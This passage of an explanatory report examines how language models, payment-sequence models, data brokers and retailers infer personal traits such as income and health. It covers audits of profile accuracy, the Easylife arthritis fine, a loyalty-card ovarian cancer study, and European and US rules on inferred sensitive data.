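These accuracy figures come entirely from participants' own ratings. People usually know whether they have a diagnosis, but they can easily agree with a vague statement, such as one about "you or someone close to you". Radway and colleagues compare their results with a figure of 24.4% from an earlier study of data brokers' accuracy on gender and age. That study tested brokers on specified traits, while PRIVA-SEE could select its five most promising guesses from anything it found. The comparison therefore doesn't show that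 language models are twice as accurate as advertising profiles.

Many inferences concerned other people. The subject was the participant or someone close to them in 23.9% of inferences, a relative or partner in 9.6%, and a child in 2.2%. A calendar entry with a woman's name and the word "Ultrasound" revealed that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant, although she had not agreed to share anything. The phone directly contained a fact about someone else, whereas inferences about others in Acemoglu and colleagues' model depend on correlated traits.

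The most common error, at 33.3%, was a wrong assumption about income. For example, the model might infer that someone was rich because they lived in a rich neighbourhood, which is an ecological fallacy. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, and some worried about what others might do with false information about them. By the end of the study, they were less willing to share their data with apps, especially their photos.

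### Models trained on payments

Several financial companies have adapted the technique behind language models to payments by training a model on sequences of transactions instead of text. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns by predicting missing or future parts of the records, so it needs no labels. Banks can test a model's predictions against what customers later do.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. The model converts each payment into a short series of codes called tokens. One token records whether money came in or went out, another places the amount in one of 21 ranges, and three give the month, day and weekday. The rest represent the payment's description, such as a shop's name, in pieces. This format fits 81 payments into the space that about 31 would take up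 as ordinary text. The model learns to predict each token from those before it, and in doing so learns to reduce a customer's history to a list of numbers that summarises their financial behaviour.

In the second stage, the bank trained the model on customers labelled by whether they were 65 days late with a payment six months after the date of the score. The bank combined the payment history with 291 conventional features, such as average spending and credit-bureau scores. It trained the model on 203 million records and tested it on 2 million from a different period.

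The AUC was 1.25% higher than that of the bank's existing model, which used decision trees and only the conventional features. If the old AUC was 0.800, for example, the new one would be 0.810. Braithwaite and colleagues say a gain one-third that size usually brings a significant business benefit. The bank now uses the model in credit decisions for more than 100 million customers. The same method improved the F1 score for predicting income by 7.54%.

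Payment histories alone did worse than the conventional features alone, and the combination did best. The team also tried starting from general language models, including two versions of Qwen3, but these did no better than Nubank's own model when all the models had a similar number of payments to read. A language model's general knowledge can substitute for labels when a company has none, but it seems to add little when a bank has millions.

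*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the financial company Revolut pretrained on 24 billion events, including payments, trades, messages and app activity, from 26 million users. During pretraining, the model fills in hidden parts of the records. The largest version's AUC for predicting which borrowers would default within 12 months was 12.4% higher than that of Revolut's previous model. Revolut treats the actual AUCs as commercially sensitive, but the previous model's can't have been above 0.89, because an AUC can't exceed 1.

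Pretraining explains only a small part of this gain. The medium-sized version beat the old model by 10.1%, but beat the same model trained only on the credit data by just 1.6%. The rest of the gain must have come from other differences, such as the model's design or the detail in the records.

The gains also vary widely by task. The AUC for predicting which customers would be profitable rose by only 2.6%. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, points out that making the model a hundred times larger hardly helped it recognise subscription payments. The model scored 47.1% lower than Revolut's existing system at detecting money laundering. It processes each customer separately, while laundering often shows up in the connections between accounts.

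*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Visa to predict the next payment on a card, including the merchant and the amount. Visa has more than 150 million merchants, too many to calculate a probability for each one at every training step, so the model only has to distinguish the real merchant from a random sample of others. The team reports that the model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's existing systems. They also report an improvement in recommendation systems, given as 104% in the abstract and 90% in the introduction.

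A company can reuse a pretrained model for many purposes. Revolut adapted one such model to credit scoring, fraud detection, product recommendations and predicting which customers would open a marketing message. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to extend purpose limitation to trained models would restrict such reuse. These models also make it harder to explain a decision to a customer. A bank can tell someone that their average spending counted against them, but a long list of numbers learned from thousands of payments has no plain meaning.

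## How accurate data brokers' and retailers' profiles are

The few audits that researchers have managed to carry out found that many of the labels data brokers attach to people are wrong and that some are no better than guesses. A company that buys a ready-made list of dog owners usually can't check it, because it doesn't know how the seller made the list or who really owns a dog. By contrast, a bank that predicts missed payments can wait and see which customers miss them.

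### How brokers make and sell a segment

A data broker typically collects browsing records from many websites, using cookies (small files that sites store in a browser). It may add purchases, public records and locations from phone apps. It then infers traits with simple rules or a trained model. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) explain in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* that a broker might label someone female for visiting websites about make-up. Everyone with the label goes into a segment, which the broker sells to advertisers at a fixed price per thousand ads shown.

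Wolfie Christl, a researcher at Cracked Labs, found one marketplace's catalogue of segments on the website of Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. The Markup's *From "Heavy Purchasers" of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) analyses the file. It dates from May 2021 and has 650,000 rows, each of which names a segment and its supplier, but no individuals. It lists 93 suppliers, and companies owned by Oracle supplied 36% of the segments.

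Many segments are ordinary, such as "Dunkin Donuts Visitors" and people who had bought a Subaru. Others cover heavy buyers of pregnancy tests, people prone to depression, and people who feel they "get a raw deal out of life". The name of a list for an ADHD drug includes "NO COLORADO", apparently because of that state's privacy law. Some rows are lists of keywords that keep ads away from certain articles, so the file describes fewer than 650,000 different groups of people.

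When someone opens a web page with ad space, a platform offers the space to bidders and sends them the device's advertising ID, its IP address and often its rough location. A bidder that finds the ID in a depression segment may bid more for a company that sells antidepressants. A broker that records a visit to an article about depression could easily mistake the reader for a patient. In The Markup's example, the reader opened the article because a friend has the illness.

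A segment's name also doesn't show whether the supplier recorded the trait or predicted it. "Neuroticism – Easily Deflated" sounds like a personality test result. If the supplier inferred it from spending, it is probably not much better than a guess, since Gladstone and colleagues could learn very little about personality from a year of bank payments.

Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the grocery chain Food Lion for his data and found his household described as "Tough Times". This is a segment of Mosaic, a household classification that the credit bureau Experian sells. A 2014 Experian document describes the segment's members as older, poorer and ethnically diverse single people, mostly in inner-city apartments. Bowers is married and said the income figures were "way off". He suspected this was because his store is in a low-income area. If so, the label rests on the same kind of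 reasoning as Austrian Post's party ratings. Experian replied that it builds its segments from "anonymized, aggregated and modeled data" and never shares information about individuals, and that the segments The Markup asked about were outdated. But the label was in Food Lion's file on Bowers, so a store could still use it to decide how to treat him.

### Checking the labels against known people

In late 2016, Neumann and colleagues compared brokers' labels with what members of Pureprofile, a survey panel, had said about themselves. They matched the members' cookies to the brokers' records over four weeks. When a broker had labelled a member "male", for example, the team checked whether the member was a man. The table gives the average precision for each label alongside the team's estimate of the base rate.

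| Label | Brokers | Precision | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, aged 25–54 | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.9 |
| Male | 14 | 42.3% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in sport | 14 | 87.4% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% | 1.3 |

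The brokers seem to have done worse than chance at identifying men, but this may be partly because the base rates describe the general population, and a survey panel may have more women than men. If only 42% of the tested members were men, a "male" label assigned at random would have been right 42% of the time. One broker's "male" label was right for 25.7% of the people who had it. If half the panel had been male, people with that label would have been more likely than other members to be women, which would be an odd result if the broker was guessing at random.

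Accuracy for men was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in those with children. Neumann and colleagues suggest that members of larger households share devices, so one person's browsing affects another's profile. This is plausible, but the gap would also appear if more mothers than fathers had joined the panel.

The results for interests look better than they are. A member counted as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once, for business or pleasure, or to read about travel. The base rate of 56% is the share of Australians with a passport, but surely more people than that would like to travel. The team deliberately chose low base rates, which favors the brokers.

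### Whether the data paid for itself

In another test, six ad-buying platforms each ran a charity campaign in Australia aimed at men aged 25 to 54, choosing both the data and the websites. According to the audience-measurement company Nielsen, an average of 59% of the ads reached the intended group, ranging from 40% to 72%. The lift was 2.2, much better than the brokers' labels achieved alone. The platforms may have done well by picking websites that men visit, but the test could not separate the effect of the websites from that of the data.

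Neumann and colleagues compared this gain with typical prices. A thousand ordinary banner ads cost $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it. They reach about 265 men of the right age without targeting and 590 with it, so targeting raises the cost of reaching 1,000 such men from $6.30 to $7.12. For video ads, which cost $11.98 per thousand without targeting and $18.90 with it, targeting lowers the cost of reaching 1,000 such men from about $45 to $32.

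If ads shown to people outside the target group are worthless, targeting pays when the lift is greater than the ratio of the price of targeted ads to the price of untargeted ads. That ratio is 2.5 for banners and 1.6 for video. The data alone added $1.33 per thousand ads, a large share of the cost of a banner but not of a video ad. Targeting with a lift of only 1.3 could therefore be worthwhile for video if the advertiser could avoid most of the other fees.

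### Whose profiles are worse

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) studied how a profile's accuracy depends on the person it describes. According to a summary by team member Sapiezynski (2024), they ran five field tests with 15 brokers. People with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. Race, sex, occupation and household type often mattered too, but this varied between countries.

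In their slides on the work, Neumann and Tucker suggest that accurate profiling may be a rich person's concern, while inaccuracy may be a bigger problem for people on low incomes. Someone whose profile is missing or wrong could miss a useful offer. But poor people also have reason to fear accurate profiles. A seller of expensive loans could use a segment such as "Tight Money" to find people desperate for cash.

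### Audits from 2025 and 2026

These field tests relied on cookies from about a decade ago, and advertisers now also target televisions and phones. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) tested instead whether brokers connect a device to the right household. Six data providers submitted their links between IP addresses and postal addresses. Truthset checked these links using records from two internet providers and an online television service, companies that know which address belongs to which customer.

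On average, 13% of the links were correct, and the best provider reached 18%. Links between IP addresses and email addresses were correct 16% of the time. A wrong link attaches even an accurate label to the wrong person. Internet providers often reassign IP addresses, so a link that was correct in December may lead to another household in February.

Truthset combines these errors to conclude that only three cents of every advertising dollar reach the intended audience. It multiplies the 13% by the accuracy of the links between email and postal addresses (51%) and of demographic labels (43%). This counts every ad that follows a wrong link as wasted, but some of those ads reach a suitable person by luck. Suppose 20% of households own a dog, 13% of links are correct, the labels are perfect and the other ads go to random households. The share of ads that reach dog owners is then

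0.13 + 0.87 × 0.20 = 30.4%

This is a lift of 1.5, even though 87% of the links are wrong.

A 2026 study by the data company Adstra also found that targeting televisions by IP address usually fails. PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* notes that Adstra and Truthset both sell products that advertisers might buy in response to such findings. The figures may still be right, but researchers without products to sell have mostly done smaller studies.

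In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) asked brokers for the data they held on a member of the research team. Four sent vague inferences, with several age ranges or contradictory interests, and two wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers entered test profiles on a site that sells sales leads, then bought one back. Two attributes in the purchased profile were wrong, perhaps because the seller had filled gaps with placeholder values or another broker's data.

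Data brokers' records can be wrong even when the information comes from public records. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compared two large property-data brokers with county records. The brokers' prices were wrong for 1% to 2% of matched home sales, typically by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and 12% to 15% of sales were missing from their data. Brokers sell data to one another, so one company's error can spread to many others.

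### Kroger's file on Hazem Salem

Retailers know more than most brokers about what their customers buy, but they also guess many other things about them. In 2025, Consumer Reports investigated the profiles that Kroger keeps on its roughly 63 million customers. One customer, Hazem Salem, requested his file under Oregon's new privacy law and received 62 pages.

| | Kroger's file | Salem |
|---|---|---|
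| Sex | Female | Male |
| Household | 2 people | 3 people |
| Education | High school | College graduate |
| Income | $66,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Likelihood of taking a cruise | 6 out of 7 | Doesn't want to |
| Likelihood of owning a dog | 4 out of 7 | No pets |

The first four entries are errors, but the last two are harder to judge. A dog score of 4 is the middle of the scale, so it may mean only that Kroger did not know. A high cruise score may mean that people like Salem take more cruises than average, which could be true even if most of them never take one.

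Salem lives a few blocks from a Kroger-owned store but buys most of his food at a cheaper chain. He goes to Kroger for things like oat milk and a particular ice cream. These purchases are weak evidence of his education or income. Salem's file is only one case, so it can't show how often Kroger's profiles are wrong.

The file correctly described Salem as not loyal to Kroger. Consumer Reports argues that this label makes him likely to get fewer of the best discounts, and that the errors about his income and education might contribute. Kroger told the magazine that it personalises discounts but not the underlying prices, and that earlier purchases matter most. If Salem did lose discounts, the accurate label may have cost him more than all the errors. Kroger also said it may use demographic or online data to "filter our audiences", and that customers can ask it to correct mistakes. It would not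 disclose how it decides who is loyal.

Kroger told Salem that his data may have gone to more than 50 companies, including a large data broker, financial institutions and two tobacco companies. It said the tobacco companies get limited sales data for discounts, and that two firms that administer benefit cards get shopping data to check which products the cards cover. The investment bank Guggenheim Securities estimates that Kroger's marketing division made a profit of $527 million in 2024, or about $8 per customer.

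### Why inaccurate segments still sell

A broker that charges per thousand ads earns the same whether the people who see them are labeled correctly or not. Suppose it can sell a list of one million likely dog owners, 60% of whom own dogs, or a list of five million, 25% of whom do. If advertisers use both lists equally heavily, the larger one brings in five times as much revenue. If 20% of the population owns dogs, people on the larger list are only 1.25 times as likely as average to own one, but a buyer who sees just the list's name and size can't tell.

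Buyers could test the data themselves, but few have verified records to compare with the labels. Truthset notes that buyers usually judge data by a campaign's results, which also depend on the product, price and season. The software that measures those results may rely on the same faulty links between devices and households. A campaign can also seem successful because it reached people who would have bought the product anyway.

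People who are mislabeled rarely complain, because they don't know about the labels. Most see an irrelevant ad and ignore it, so any harm to them costs the broker nothing.

### Two kinds of harm

A correct inference can harm someone by revealing a secret or a weakness. A woman listed as a heavy buyer of pregnancy tests may not have told anyone that she is trying to have a child. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Markup that such data are especially alarming as more American states seek to punish people for getting reproductive health care. Companies can also harm people by acting on wrong inferences, for example by underestimating someone's income and withholding an offer meant for people who earn more.

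Correcting errors in a profile can conflict with protecting privacy. Salem could correct his income only by telling Kroger what he earns, and the company could then use the true figure. More accurate models would also expose more people's secrets to companies, though fewer people would miss an offer by mistake.

### Seeing, correcting and deleting an inference

California's privacy act defines personal information to include inferences that a company draws to create a profile of a consumer. A state legislator asked the Attorney General whether people could therefore see inferences that a company generated itself. The office's *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concluded that they could, and gave "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter" as examples of inferences.

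According to WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022), the California Attorney General's opinion says a company must disclose an inference about a person on request if it derived the inference from information covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and used it to create a profile of that person. A company that calls an inference a trade secret has to prove it. It can keep its algorithm secret, but that doesn't entitle it to withhold the algorithm's inferences about someone. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, though they give such opinions weight, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022).

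Deleting an inference is harder than seeing it. The act lets people delete only the information that a company collected from them, which doesn't include a company's inference that a shopper is pregnant. Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask companies to correct inaccurate information, but this doesn't help a shopper who wants an accurate inference removed.

Under a separate law, the Delete Act of 2023, Californians can send one deletion request to more than 650 registered data brokers through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The platform converts identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers into scrambled codes, and brokers look for matching codes in their records. State rules require them to delete inferences too. Brokers began processing requests on 1 August 2026 and have up to 90 days to report the result.

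By early October, over 550,000 people, about 1.4% of California's population, had signed up for DROP, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). At least one broker had deleted data for 99% of them, and at least 100 brokers had for 70%. These figures don't measure how much data the brokers kept, or how many brokers missed a record because they had filed it under an old email address.

DROP doesn't cover information that people gave directly to a company, so a shopper can't use it to erase a supermarket's own records of her purchases. Deleting a broker's record of her also leaves the broker's model intact. A store that still has her purchase records could use a similar model to make the same guess.

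Requests outside DROP often fail. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data Are Not Following California's Strict Privacy Laws* (2026) describes a study of how 250 brokers handle privacy requests, which found that 43% made it impossible for people to exercise all their rights. *Let My Data Go* (2026) reports sending brokers requests in the names of invented people. Some replies were wrong, and others left it unclear whether anyone had considered the request. Since the people didn't exist, the test couldn't show whether brokers delete real records. In a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), only one of five companies said it paid outside auditors to check both whether people could find its opt-out page and whether their requests succeeded.

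### A right to reasonable inferences

Under all these rights, people have to discover and challenge an inference after a company has made it. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and ethics at Oxford, proposed in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that companies should have to justify some inferences before making them. They argued that European law protects the data a company collects much better than the conclusions it draws. Their proposal covers inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, and inferences that are hard to verify but affect important decisions.

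The company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result. If the rule applied to Kroger's income estimates, Kroger would have to defend using groceries to guess income and using income to choose discounts. It would also have to report how often the estimates are right, which no audit has established. But a grocery discount may not be an important enough decision for the rule to apply.

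The Austrian courts have since held that an inference about a named person is personal data even if it is false, which addresses part of Wachter and Mittelstadt's complaint. That holding doesn't require a company to show that its method works.

Companies could object that such explanations would be expensive and expose trade secrets. In the United States, they could also invoke free speech, since the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling and using pharmacy records for marketing in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). People also might not use the right. In a 2017 paper on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use such rights. Requiring companies to justify inferences in advance avoids some of this problem, but only if a regulator checks the justifications.

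It is unclear what makes an inference about one person reasonable. A perfectly calibrated model might give a caretaker who buys packing tape for work a 12% chance of moving house. Even if the company could show that its method is reliable, he could show that the estimate is wrong for him, but only by telling the company what his job is.

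## Health conditions inferred from shopping

Easylife, a British catalogue company, inferred that customers who bought jar openers had arthritis and telephoned them to sell joint patches, without telling them about the inference. Researchers at Imperial College London, who asked for consent, are studying whether purchases of indigestion medicine could be used to warn women of ovarian cancer. Arthritis is far more common than ovarian cancer, which greatly affects how often such inferences are right.

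### Easylife's trigger products

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, came across Easylife while investigating a telemarketing firm that made calls for it. According to the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022), Easylife linked 122 "trigger products" to health conditions and treated the purchase of any of 80 of them as a sign of arthritis. The ICO's press release (2022), which lists only those 80 products as triggers, gives a jar opener and a dinner tray as examples.

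Between August 2019 and August 2020, Easylife gave the telemarketing firm data on 428,531 customers. The list was narrowed to 145,400 people based on what they had bought, how recently, how often and for how much. The firm tried to call them 257,490 times. The caller claimed to be a "Health Advisor" and asked whether the customer had ordered the product for arthritis or an injury. After asking more about the symptoms, the caller recommended patches containing the supplement glucosamine. The ICO counted all 145,400 people as profiled, although Easylife said that some of the calls were to sell face masks.

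Easylife seems to have written its rules by hand. The notice mentions no training data, no statistical model and no test of how many buyers had arthritis. The guess may still have been right fairly often, because many customers were elderly and arthritis is common in old age. If 25% of customers had arthritis and were three times as likely as the others to buy a jar opener, half of the buyers would have arthritis. The rest might have bought one for a relative or because of an old wrist injury.

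Easylife could easily have measured this, since its callers were already asking customers about arthritis. A customer who answered "yes" also confirmed the company's guess by disclosing her illness to a salesperson.

### The ICO's reasoning and the fine

The ICO held that the purchase records were personal data and that using them to decide whom to call was profiling. When Easylife also used them to choose products for an illness the customer probably had, it was processing special category data. The ICO added that this was true "irrespective of the level of statistical confidence" Easylife had in its inferences. Otherwise, a company could avoid the strictest rules by never checking whether its guesses were right.

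Easylife replied that it sold lifestyle products, made no inferences about health and stored only transactions. This was hard to reconcile with its script, which included a question about arthritis. It also argued that customers had consented because its privacy policy mentioned products "that might be of interest to you". The ICO did not believe any customer would have understood this to mean health profiling. Easylife had relied on its legitimate business interests, which are not enough for special category data. The ICO concluded that only explicit consent would have made the campaign lawful.

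Easylife had once stated on a form that its marketing would not involve special category data because the offers were "generic", but that form was for a different campaign, which did not profile anyone. The company also said that its elderly customers were "often glad to talk to someone about their medical conditions". Some probably were, but a lonely customer who enjoys the call may also find it harder to refuse the patches. The ICO had received no complaints, which it attributed to customers not knowing about the profiling.

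In October 2022, the ICO fined Easylife £1.35 million. The ICO started from £750,000 and reached £850,000 after several adjustments, including an increase because Easylife had not assessed the campaign's risks in advance. It then added £500,000 because it did not think £850,000 would effectively deter a company with an annual turnover of £51.6 million. Easylife told the ICO that 2020 had been exceptionally profitable and that it expected turnover of about £26 million and a substantial loss in 2022.

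Easylife appealed, and in March 2023 the ICO (2023) agreed to reduce the fine to £250,000, about £1.70 for each person profiled. Easylife accepted the ICO's findings, and the tribunal approved the agreement without having to rule on whether the ICO had interpreted the law correctly. Easylife did not appeal against a separate fine of £130,000 for more than 1.3 million unsolicited marketing calls.

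Easylife told the ICO that it would stop using trigger products and would call customers regardless of what they had bought. This would end the health inferences, but more people without arthritis may get calls about joint patches.

### The Cancer Loyalty Card Study

The early symptoms of ovarian cancer, such as bloating and stomach pain, resemble those of common complaints, so women often treat them with over-the-counter medicines. *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis* (Brewer, Hirst and colleagues, 2023) cites a five-year survival rate of 93% for women diagnosed at the earliest stage and 20% for those diagnosed at the latest. Britain does not recommend routine screening for the disease. The study examined whether women's shopping changed before diagnosis.

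With the women's explicit consent, the researchers requested up to six years of loyalty-card records from two British retailers. They had hoped to recruit 500 women with ovarian cancer and 500 without, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment, and many of the women without cancer did not provide enough proof of identity. They obtained usable records for 153 women with the disease and 120 without it.

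The women with cancer in the study were on average 13 years older than those without it. To allow for this, the team matched each patient with two women of similar age who held the same loyalty cards. Only 77 women without cancer appear in these matches, so the analysis used each about four times on average. Chronic heartburn in just one of them could therefore noticeably change the results.

The groups differed most eight months before diagnosis, when the odds ratio for buying pain and indigestion medicines was 2.9 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.1). An odds ratio is the odds of something in one group divided by its odds in another. Here the team seems to have counted purchases rather than women, so if these medicines made up 1% of what the women without cancer bought, they would have made up about 2.8% of what the patients bought. This doesn't mean that a woman who buys them is 2.9 times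 as likely to have cancer. A few patients who bought a lot of medicine could account for much of the difference, and the confidence interval is probably too narrow because one woman's purchases aren't independent.

A second analysis, which compared each patient with her matches and adjusted for household size and use of the contraceptive pill, found a smaller effect. The odds ratio for indigestion medicines was 1.38 (1.04 to 1.83) nine months before diagnosis. For pain medicines it was 1.18 19 months before diagnosis, with no significant difference in the final year. When the team combined the two kinds of medicine, as in the first analysis, the increase was no longer significant.

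Some of these results may be due to chance. Testing three measures in each of 24 months makes 72 comparisons, of which three or four would be significant at the usual 5% level even if the purchases had nothing to do with cancer. The paper highlights three, and one of them, at 15 months, is in the opposite direction. The pattern among women diagnosed at a late stage is more persuasive, because their purchases of indigestion medicine stood out in each of the last six months.

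The highest AUC for indigestion medicines was 0.65, at 13 months before diagnosis. This is the best of 24 monthly figures, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy. It also covers only women who had bought indigestion medicine during the two years. At these shops, 59% of the patients and 63% of the matched women without cancer had bought none, so whether a woman buys indigestion medicine is almost useless for predicting cancer.

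### How many flagged women would have cancer

More than half of the women in the study had ovarian cancer, a far higher proportion than among shoppers. Cancer Research UK's *Ovarian cancer incidence statistics* report 22.4 new cases a year per 100,000 women and girls in the UK. The rate is higher among women over 50, who account for 82% of about 7,500 annual cases, according to Ovarian Cancer Action's *Key ovarian cancer statistics in the UK*. The country has roughly 13 million women of that age, so their rate is about 47 per 100,000.

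Brewer and colleagues do not report what share of women with and without cancer a purchase alert would flag. If it flagged 10% of women without cancer, and the odds ratio of 2.9 applied to women as well as to purchases (a generous assumption), it would flag about 24% of women who will be diagnosed within a year.

| Per 100,000 women | All ages | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed within a year | 22 | 47 |
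| Flagged, with cancer | 5 | 11 |
| Flagged, without cancer | 9,998 | 9,995 |
| Share of flagged women with cancer | 0.05% | 0.11% |

About one in 870 flagged women over 50 would have ovarian cancer. If the alert covered every British woman of that age, 1.3 million would be advised to see a doctor. About 1,500 of them would have the disease, and the alert would miss another 4,600 women who had it. With the adjusted odds ratio of 1.38, only about one in 1,600 flagged women would have the disease.

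In the Easylife example, buying a jar opener, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raised the probability of arthritis to 50%. A purchase with the same ratio for ovarian cancer would raise the probability of that cancer in a woman over 50 from 0.05% to only 0.14%. The ratio would have to be about 21 for even 1% of flagged women to have the cancer.

Purchases of pain and indigestion medicines are therefore far too weak a signal to use alone as a screening test. The 1.3 million extra appointments would delay care for other patients, and many women would worry needlessly, even though a message suggesting a doctor's visit is inexpensive and much less invasive than surgery. Adding age, family history and changes from a woman's usual shopping could make an alert more precise. Covering several cancers with one alert would also raise the base rate, as long as the same purchases are a sign of each.

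It is also uncertain how much an alert would help the women it correctly flagged. In the year before diagnosis, the patients in the study had visited their doctors about as often as the other women had. In a survey of 101 women, *Using Shopping Data to Improve the Diagnosis of Ovarian Cancer* found that those who bought six or more types of health product were more likely to be shopping because a doctor had attributed their symptoms to another condition. If an alert sent such a woman back to her doctor, she might only get the same diagnosis again, unless the doctor ordered tests because of the alert.

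The same kind of data can be more useful for predicting illness across a population than for identifying who is sick. *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance* reports that sudden increases in sales of pain, stomach and respiratory medicines have predicted seasonal illnesses such as influenza up to four weeks ahead. A health service can use that forecast to prepare hospitals without knowing which buyers are ill.

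### Later results and a larger study

Brewer, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Seasonal purchase of antihistamines and ovarian cancer risk*, used the same women's records to test whether buying allergy medicine is associated with a lower risk of ovarian cancer. They found no significant link overall (odds ratio 0.68, confidence interval 0.39 to 1.19). They did find one among women who bought it only in spring or summer, but dividing a small sample into subgroups often produces such results by chance.

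A larger study, CLOCS-2, began recruiting in February 2026 and is due to continue until January 2028. Toopchiani, Codling and colleagues plan to compare 1,450 people who have one of ten cancers with 1,450 people who don't, using records from Boots, a pharmacy chain, and Tesco, a supermarket (*Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)*, 2026). Doctors' practices will match the two groups by age and sex when they invite people, which should avoid the first study's shortage of suitable matches. If a participant shares a card registered to someone else in the household, that person must also consent.

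The team calculated that it needs 223 matched pairs for each cancer to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.38. It aims to recruit 250 patients for each of four cancers, including ovarian, and 75 for each of the other six. But small studies tend to overestimate statistically significant effects. If the true ratio is below 1.38, even the larger study could miss the association.

The researchers also want to define a level of purchases that could trigger an alert. Rey explains in *Researchers to use retail loyalty card data* that, if that works, the team hopes to monitor healthy volunteers and eventually prompt them to seek medical advice. Gunn (2026) acknowledges in *Could studying shopping habits help us spot cancer sooner?*, an article for the charity that funds the study, that most people who buy medicines for such symptoms do not have cancer. The retailers will not have access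 to the research data, but once the team publishes a threshold, any company with purchase records could apply it to customers who never agreed to take part.

### European rulings on inferred facts

Easylife's records contained orders for household goods, not diagnoses. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) deal with ordinary data that reveal sensitive facts. The first, in case C-184/20, came in August 2022 and concerned a Lithuanian law. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and that an ethics commission published the declarations online, including information about each person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner".

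A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though the name itself is not special category data. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court held that publishing data likely to disclose sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data. The ICO cited this ruling when it fined Easylife two months later.

A partner's name is usually much stronger evidence of sexual orientation than a jar opener is of arthritis. The medicine orders in Case C-21/23 were also weaker evidence than a partner's name. A German pharmacist used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A competing pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could consent to the use of their health data. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) ruled that a customer's name, address and order are together health data, because they link a person to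 a medicine and its uses. This applies even if the medicine is only probably for the customer, or is for someone else. The seller therefore needs the customer's explicit consent.

The Court also ruled that national laws may let competitors sue over such violations. This could help when customers don't know enough to complain, as with Easylife, because a rival is more likely to notice what a company is doing and has a commercial reason to object.

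### Whether all shopping data are sensitive

Read literally, these rulings could cover many ordinary purchases. Buying unscented lotion, which Target used in its pregnancy score, is weak evidence of pregnancy, and buying halal meat is evidence of religion. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis says in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that removing sensitive categories from a database may not be enough to avoid the rules. It says companies must also check for proxies and inferences, which are particularly hard to eliminate when machine learning is involved.

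If every supermarket had to ask for explicit consent before recording a basket of groceries, most customers would probably agree without reading the request, and they might then do the same when a company asked to use their medical records. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, did not consider the pharmacy orders health data. datenrecht.ch criticises the Court for basing its decision on the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection, which it calls the "all-purpose weapon" of data protection law. That aim could indeed justify almost any extension of the rules.

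One reply is that the pharmacy ruling concerns medicines, which have a known medical use, so it need not apply to every shop that sells jar openers. But it's unclear how this reasoning applies to products such as vitamins or pregnancy tests, which many supermarkets sell.

Another approach is to apply the strict rules only when a company uses ordinary data to make a sensitive inference. Easylife could lawfully record that a customer had bought a jar opener in order to deliver it. The ICO objected when the company used that record to select people for a sales pitch about arthritis.

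Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects information about a consumer's health, including information that a company derives from non-health data and uses to link the person to a health condition. The state's Attorney General has explained that a purchase of toilet paper or deodorant is not health data by itself but a retailer's pregnancy prediction score is. A company needs consent to collect or share health data unless it needs the data to provide a product or service the customer requested. It needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

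A rule based on use is hard to enforce because customers can't see what a company does with their records. A company could also train a model to predict who will buy joint patches without mentioning arthritis. The model would probably still give higher scores to people with arthritis, but a regulator would find no list of trigger products and no script. The CJEU's approach is harder to evade because it depends on what the data can reveal, but it burdens companies that make no inferences about health.

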